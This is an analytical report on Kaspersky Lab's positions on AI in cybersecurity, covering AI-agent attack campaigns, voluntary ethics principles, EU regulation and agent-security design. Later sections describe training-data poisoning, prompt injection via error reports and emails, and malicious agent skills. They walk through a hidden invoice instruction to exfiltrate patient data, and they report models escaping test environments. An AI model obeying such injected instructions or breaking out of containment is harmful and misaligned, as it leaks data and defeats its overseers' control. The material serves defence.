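Almost everyone who has studied these attacks agrees that the methods were old. Microsoft called the techniques used at the internet provider "largely familiar", and Zorz says much the same of the ARTEX campaign. In one ARTEX attack, on a Greek government body, the operator supplied the agent with access keys from a 2022 file. The organisation had probably never changed those keys. Changing them regularly would have stopped either a person or an AI agent from using them to get in.

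Kaspersky Lab does not really dispute this. "The common thread across these threat scenarios is speed and scale", it said in comments published by Newsbytes.PH (2026). In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) likewise described AI as a way for attackers to work faster, with people still choosing the targets. Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale, partly because the agents were unreliable. By the end of October, Vapor Panda was using agents against 200 organisations.

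Speed matters a good deal even when the methods are old. A security team that takes an hour to react to an alarm may well catch an intruder who works by hand, but at the internet provider it would have reacted long after the subscriber data was exposed. Scale matters too. CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda's list of targets grew when it adopted the tool. Google's researchers found that attackers using the automated tools they studied gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. In the attacks on educational institutions, Kaspersky Lab's detection software picked up password theft and other suspicious behaviour without having to identify an AI as the source.

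Attackers may also be using the old methods because of the models they run. In a November alert quoted by Decipher, the FBI said that most of the ARTEX installations it analysed ran on Chinese models, chiefly cheap ones from DeepSeek. It found no visible safeguards in these models when the user described the work as penetration testing. Some more capable models have already escaped a test environment or broken into real organisations during their developers' own tests.

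Tests can overstate what a model could do in a real attack, because testers may switch off its safeguards and leave the network undefended. Even so, the claim that AI only speeds up familiar methods now seems to describe what criminals did with cheap models in 2026, rather than a limit on what AI can do. Attackers are unlikely to keep using weak models once stronger ones are cheap and easy to get.

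### Does the company gain from alarm?

Kaspersky Lab has a commercial interest in making these threats sound alarming, since fear helps sell security software. The company ends its press release about the 92,000 lures by recommending its own products, and in its account of the attacks on educational institutions it credits one of them with detecting the intruders. This interest is a good reason to discount the company's adjectives and choice of headline numbers. It is a weaker reason to doubt the account of the attacks, which includes details that make them less frightening, such as the manual break-in and the two-week pause.

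Agreement from other security companies is only limited support for Kaspersky Lab's findings, because Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google also sell protection. But they compete with Kaspersky Lab and have no reason to support a company that the US government has banned. The FBI doesn't sell antivirus software, so it doesn't share their commercial interest. ThreatBook withdrew its own product because of the abuse, probably not for publicity.

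*Forbidden Hyena hacktivists use AI‑generated scripts against Russian companies* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, put the share of AI-assisted attacks on Russian companies in 2025 at under 1%. A security company has little to gain from reporting such a low figure, but it is probably an undercount, because investigators miss AI help that leaves no trace. It also predates the agent attacks of autumn 2026. Unlike Kaspersky Lab's 92,000, however, it is a share of all attacks, and it suggests that most organisations were still far more likely to face an attack without AI than one with it.

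### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

In December 2025 Kaspersky Lab's experts predicted that AI would help attackers at most stages of an attack, from preparation to deploying their tools. The prediction was right but, if anything, too cautious, because by October AI agents were also choosing the steps and moving from one to the next. Eugene Kaspersky's own five-year forecast was also too cautious.

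The experts also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to approach the best closed models on many security tasks, creating more room for misuse. The FBI's findings on DeepSeek show that such misuse occurred. But attackers do not need the best model if a cheap one lets them break in, and the FBI attributed the models' popularity to low cost and missing safeguards as well as ability.

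Their least accurate prediction so far is that attackers would try to hide their use of AI. The attacker in Trend Micro's case left whole conversations with the agent on an open server, and the one in the internet provider case ran CyberStrikeAI's control page on the same machine that directed the attack. But these are only the cases investigators caught, and an attacker who hid the AI well would probably have been counted as not using it.

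## What the company wants from AI developers and governments

Kaspersky Lab has published principles for its own use of AI, advice for businesses that build or run AI systems, and requests to governments that regulate AI. The advice on AI agents is the most useful part, because an engineer can act on it and test the result. The company's promises about its own conduct are much harder to check, and nobody can penalise it for breaking them.

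### Six principles and a hospital's file

The company presented six ethical principles for AI in cybersecurity at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto on 11 October 2023. The Forum is an annual meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy but make no binding rules. In the announcement, Anton Ivanov, the company's technology chief, said he hoped the principles would start an industry-wide discussion leading to clear guidelines (Kaspersky Lab, 2023). The full text, Kaspersky Lab's *Principles of ethical use of AI systems in cybersecurity*, invites other security companies to adopt the principles.

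A false alarm is a good test of how much the principles help a customer. Suppose a hospital updates its X-ray viewer. Kaspersky Lab's machine-learning detector has not encountered the new file before, wrongly scores it as dangerous and blocks it, and doctors can no longer open their scans.

The hospital will want to know why the model flagged the file. Under the transparency principle, the company tells customers that it uses AI, explains in general how its products work and makes its models "interpretable to the maximum extent possible". The hospital can easily check whether the company discloses its use of AI, but only the company can judge how much interpretation is possible. Reading the source code at a transparency centre won't help, because the reason lies in the numbers the model learned in training, which even the company's own engineers may struggle to interpret.

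The safety principle is mostly about attackers who trick a model into making mistakes. The company promises AI-specific audits, red-teaming (in which friendly experts attack the system), less reliance on other people's training data and several layers of protection. It also prefers to run models on its own servers rather than on customers' machines. That could help the hospital, because the company can correct a model on its servers for everyone at once. But customers' computers then have to send the company more data, which is part of what worried the governments that banned its software. Outsiders can check the results more easily than the methods, since independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives count the false alarms that antivirus products raise. The company has not committed to any particular error rate.

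The company's earlier draft, its proposal for the Kyoto session, required developers to ensure that security AI "does not negatively affect users or their infrastructure". It appears in the Internet Governance Forum's *Ethical principles for the use of AI in cybersecurity* (2023). The final text has no such requirement, so the draft would have served the hospital better.

Human control means that specialists monitor the system and adjust its verdicts "as required", as Kaspersky Lab put it in a shorter version of the principles. They do not approve each verdict. Genie Gan told the session that the company finds more than 400,000 new malicious files a day, nearly five a second. The detector therefore blocks the hospital's file before any specialist reviews it, and a specialist may look at it only after the hospital complains. The hospital can time the correction, but the company has promised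 no deadline, and outsiders can't see how closely its specialists monitor the system.

The blocked file may also contain patients' names, and the software may upload it for analysis. The company promises to limit the data it processes in such cases and to disguise or remove identities "wherever possible". This privacy principle adds little to European data protection law, which already binds the company when it handles such data. Regulators can check this promise by demanding the company's records, and they can fine the company.

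The company also promises to use AI "solely for defensive purposes". An outsider could confirm this only by proving that the company had never used it for anything else. The hospital couldn't tell a mistake from sabotage, because in both cases the antivirus blocks a harmless file. Governments banned the company's software because of essentially the same problem, which a promise can't solve.

Openness to dialogue is the easiest promise to verify because much of the dialogue is public. For example, Kaspersky Lab posted the principles on a European Commission forum and asked for feedback. The hospital can expect somebody to listen to its complaint, but none of the six principles entitles it to an explanation, a prompt correction or compensation. It would have to rely on its contract or the courts for those.

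### The panel in Kyoto

The official report of the Kyoto session called for "risk-based regulation on AI and international governance standards". Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. Company employees helped organise the session, Gan moderated it, and another employee, Gladys Yiadom, was its rapporteur. The call is therefore better evidence of what the company wanted than of what independent experts thought.

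The report also mentioned only the majority's preference in an online poll. According to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, 63% of voters wanted lawmakers to update existing cybersecurity rules, 38% wanted AI in cybersecurity regulated as heavily as generative AI, and nobody chose no regulation. Those percentages could come from as few as eight voters, so the poll is weak evidence of wider opinion.

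Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a cybersecurity lawyer at the University of Bremen who helped organise the session, saw no need for a special law on AI in cybersecurity. He argued that European law already requires companies to use "state of the art" protection without naming a technology, and that criminal law covers hacking whatever tool the hacker uses. But he said that self-regulation was not enough and that supervisors needed more money and staff. In his view, the likelihood of being caught deters companies more than the severity of the punishment. This is a serious objection to the six principles, because outsiders would have little chance of detecting most violations.

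Anastasiya Kazakova of DiploFoundation, who used to work for Kaspersky Lab, had more faith in voluntary action. She expected the large markets to pass conflicting laws and thought lawmakers should regulate AI's effects on people, whatever the technology. She suggested that AI companies list their components and data sources. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, who heads a Moroccan AI centre, considered regulation crucial and doubted that most people understand what they agree to when they share data. That doubt also applies to antivirus telemetry. Noushin Shabab, a GReAT researcher, had just told the session that Kaspersky Lab makes sure its users know about the data they contribute and consent to sharing it.

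An audience member worried that ethical limits would disadvantage defenders against attackers who had none. Kazakova replied that striking back was a job for law enforcement. Her answer addresses counterattacks but not whether a defender who waits for a human decision can keep up with an automated intruder.

### Riyadh and the AI Pact

At the next year's Forum, on 18 December 2024 in Riyadh, the company presented its Guidelines for Secure Development and Deployment of AI Systems, which are for organisations that build products on other companies' models. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Cybersecurity in AI* (2024), most security standards addressed either the makers of those models or risk management in general, and gave these organisations little practical help. The topics in the guidelines include staff training, threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how),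 testing, updates and reporting flaws.

The panel that discussed the guidelines had also helped to write them, but one member questioned the company's wider aim of getting governments to harmonise their security standards. Melodena Stephens, who teaches technology governance in Dubai, thought harmonisation desirable but doubted that it could happen soon, because countries disagree about human rights and privacy and are growing further apart politically. She preferred to make existing standards easier to understand and use.

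By then the company had also joined the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to help businesses prepare for the EU AI Act. More than a hundred companies signed first, according to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), and Kaspersky Lab followed in November 2024. Its three core pledges were to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify any of its systems that the Act might treat as high-risk, and teach its staff about AI (Kaspersky Lab, 2025). It also pledged to assess risks to people's rights, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and inform employees about AI at work.

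The company's account of its first year, *Going beyond the baseline* by Shlychkova and Fonarev, is mostly about teaching. It describes a compulsory course for all employees, training for teachers and parents, and workshops for small businesses in Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. It mentions internal security policies for AI but gives no results from the search for high-risk systems or the assessment of risks to people's rights. The company may have done both, but outsiders can't tell from its report. The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers achievements* doesn't show whether it did either, because it credits all signatories only with having "initiated internal processes" to meet the core pledges.

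### Promises compared with law

| | Ethical principles | AI Pact | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Six general promises in the company's own words | Three core pledges, plus any others a signatory chooses | Detailed duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight |
| Outside checks | Visits to transparency centres | Signatories report on themselves | Regulators can demand documents and investigate |
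| Penalties | None | None | For most breaches, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The law is less strict than the table may suggest. Makers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance before selling them, and regulators may never check. The company's malware detector probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from the "safety components" of critical infrastructure. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is likely to matter more to the hospital. It classifies antivirus software as an important product, and its main duties apply from December 2027.

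Kaspersky Lab supports the AI Act in general but wants it to regulate protective systems more lightly. It said so in comments on the Digital Omnibus, a Commission proposal to simplify parts of the Act. Shlychkova and Fonarev write that the company asked for clarity, proportionality, and a distinction between high-risk AI and AI that protects people or makes systems more resilient. The request is reasonable because attackers change their methods daily, and a security company that needed lengthy approval for each new model would leave its customers exposed.

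But a protective purpose doesn't make a product harmless. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks. A law based on risk should consider what happens when a product fails as well as its purpose.

These are the company's positions, and Eugene Kaspersky's own are less clear. In the announcement about the AI Pact, he said that the drive for innovation must be "balanced with proper risk management", a general view that few people would dispute. No statement by him on the AI Act's specific duties or fines has surfaced, though he may well have made one.

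### How attackers turn AI systems against their owners

The company's technical advice starts from three ways to corrupt an AI system, one of which is to poison the training data. If an attacker adds enough malicious files labelled "safe" to a detector's training examples, the detector may learn to let similar files through. The fault is then hard to find in the finished model.

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone with no access to the model's training hides a command in a web page or an email and waits for an AI agent to read it. Kaspersky Lab has described a test in which researchers exploited Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Sentry accepts these reports without checking who sent them, and companies let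 AI agents read them. The researchers got responses from agents at more than a hundred real companies.

Attackers can also offer an agent a malicious "skill", an add-on of instructions and code that teaches it a new task. Early in 2026, security researchers found hundreds of malicious skills in the public store for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. A malicious skill is like an infected app, but its harmful part may be plain English, which a scanner looking for malicious code can miss.

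Kaspersky Lab's *AI agents in your organization* (2026) concedes that language models are unpredictable and mix instructions with data, which makes "bulletproof security impossible". It therefore advises on how to limit the damage.

### Cyber immunity for agents

In October 2026 the company published a guide, "AI agent security through the lens of Cyber Immunity". CNews reported that the company launched it at a Russian technology forum and aimed it mainly at heads of security and IT. Cyber immunity is the company's name for building a system in isolated parts, so that an attacker who breaks into one cannot stop the critical functions.

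Gibson (2026), in *Kaspersky issues guidelines on securing AI agents*, lists four principles. Three match the precautions in Eugene Kaspersky's November column: distrusting the model, separating the parts and refusing whatever the rules do not expressly allow. The fourth is to keep the set of components that must be trustworthy as small as possible. His view and company policy therefore coincide on agents. The ideas are much older than the company; the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended small, simple protection mechanisms and refusal by default in 1975.

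Suppose the hospital now uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An attacker emails it an invoice with a hidden instruction to send out the patient list and pay a new bank account, and the model is completely fooled. In a system built on the guide's principles, the attack might go like this:

1. The agent looks for the patient list. It runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment that holds only invoices, so it finds nothing to send.
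2. It tries to email a file to the attacker anyway. Each request has to pass through a checker, an ordinary program outside the model. The rules allow no outgoing email, so the checker refuses.
3. It asks to pay the new account. The checker examines the details of the request as well as its type, finds that the account isn't on the hospital's list of suppliers, and refuses again.
4. It asks to pay a listed supplier. The rules allow this, but a payment is hard to reverse, so the checker holds it until an employee confirms.

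The sandbox, the checker and the supplier list don't depend on the model detecting the trick. The hospital has to trust them, but they are much smaller and more predictable than a language model, so engineers have a realistic chance of finding their faults.

An attacker who works for a listed supplier could send an invoice for goods that never arrived. If the account is correct and the amount is normal, the checker would let the request through, because it compares requests with rules and can't verify the delivery. The employee who confirms the payment may see only the agent's summary, which is based on the false invoice. The company recognises both problems. In its January post, it describes attackers persuading a customer-service bot to pay refunds with a tool it is allowed to use, and warns that people tend to approve what a confident agent recommends.

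Tighter permissions would reduce this danger but also make the agent less useful. This trade-off is clear from the company's own definition of cyber immunity, which covers attacks on a system's critical functions "in the usage scenarios specified at the design stage" (TechNave, *Kaspersky's "Cyber Immunity" concept aims to develop systems with innate protection*). That suits a device with one fixed job, but people often buy agents for tasks that nobody specified in advance. The more freedom they give an agent, the less the definition covers.

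Tushkanov, the company's head of AI research, says the principles "map directly" onto systems built on language models. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls agents "a qualitative shift in how software operates". Both claims are probably right, since old methods can still confine an agent, but its owner can no longer list everything it might try. Isolation can fail too, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July.

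Kulashova, the company vice-president, argued in an interview with the newspaper Vedomosti on 24 November 2026 that people cannot yet fully trust AI agents. She discussed how to control what agents do and said that, for now, the whole world is learning to live with this. Her caution fits the guide, but "yet" may be too hopeful. If a model can't reliably separate instructions from data, a more capable one may still need a checker, and it will probably be better at finding gaps in the rules.

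### The phone that cannot be hacked

Kaspersky has made the bolder claim that the same approach can produce a phone nobody can hack. He has reason to want one, because in 2023 his company discovered that spies had broken into dozens of its employees' iPhones with messages that the owners didn't have to open.

A phone with few functions, built in isolated parts, could well be much harder to break into than an ordinary smartphone, though still far from impossible. By the company's definition, cyber immunity means only that the "overwhelming majority" of types of attack will fail, and Kaspersky himself wrote in November that no system is completely invulnerable. A lack of known break-ins would prove little while few people carried the phone, since attackers would have little reason to try. Better evidence would be a long public trial in which independent experts were given the device and its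 code and offered a large reward for breaking into it. Even a successful trial would show only that the phone was very expensive to hack, but that is a more sensible goal than making it impossible to hack.

### Should each country build its own?

Kaspersky also objects to national technological isolation. He argues that when countries cut themselves off, each spends money on what others have already built, and some lose out. In security, for example, an antivirus company that sees attacks in many countries can warn one about malware that first appeared in another, but it sees fewer attacks whenever a market closes. His company's call for common AI standards follows the same logic.

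The case for sovereign control is that countries relying on the same supplier are all vulnerable through it. A foreign government can order a company to spy or to stop serving customers abroad. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many Western technology companies left Russia, and Russian organisations that depended on them had to find replacements quickly. On this view, duplicated investment insures against such risks. It is easiest to justify for systems a country can't do without, such as power grids and hospitals, and much harder for everything else.

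Kaspersky's argument suits a company that foreign governments have shut out, but it isn't purely self-interested, because isolation also helps his company at home. A 2022 presidential decree barred important Russian organisations from using security products made in "unfriendly" countries, starting in January 2025, which removed many of the company's foreign competitors.
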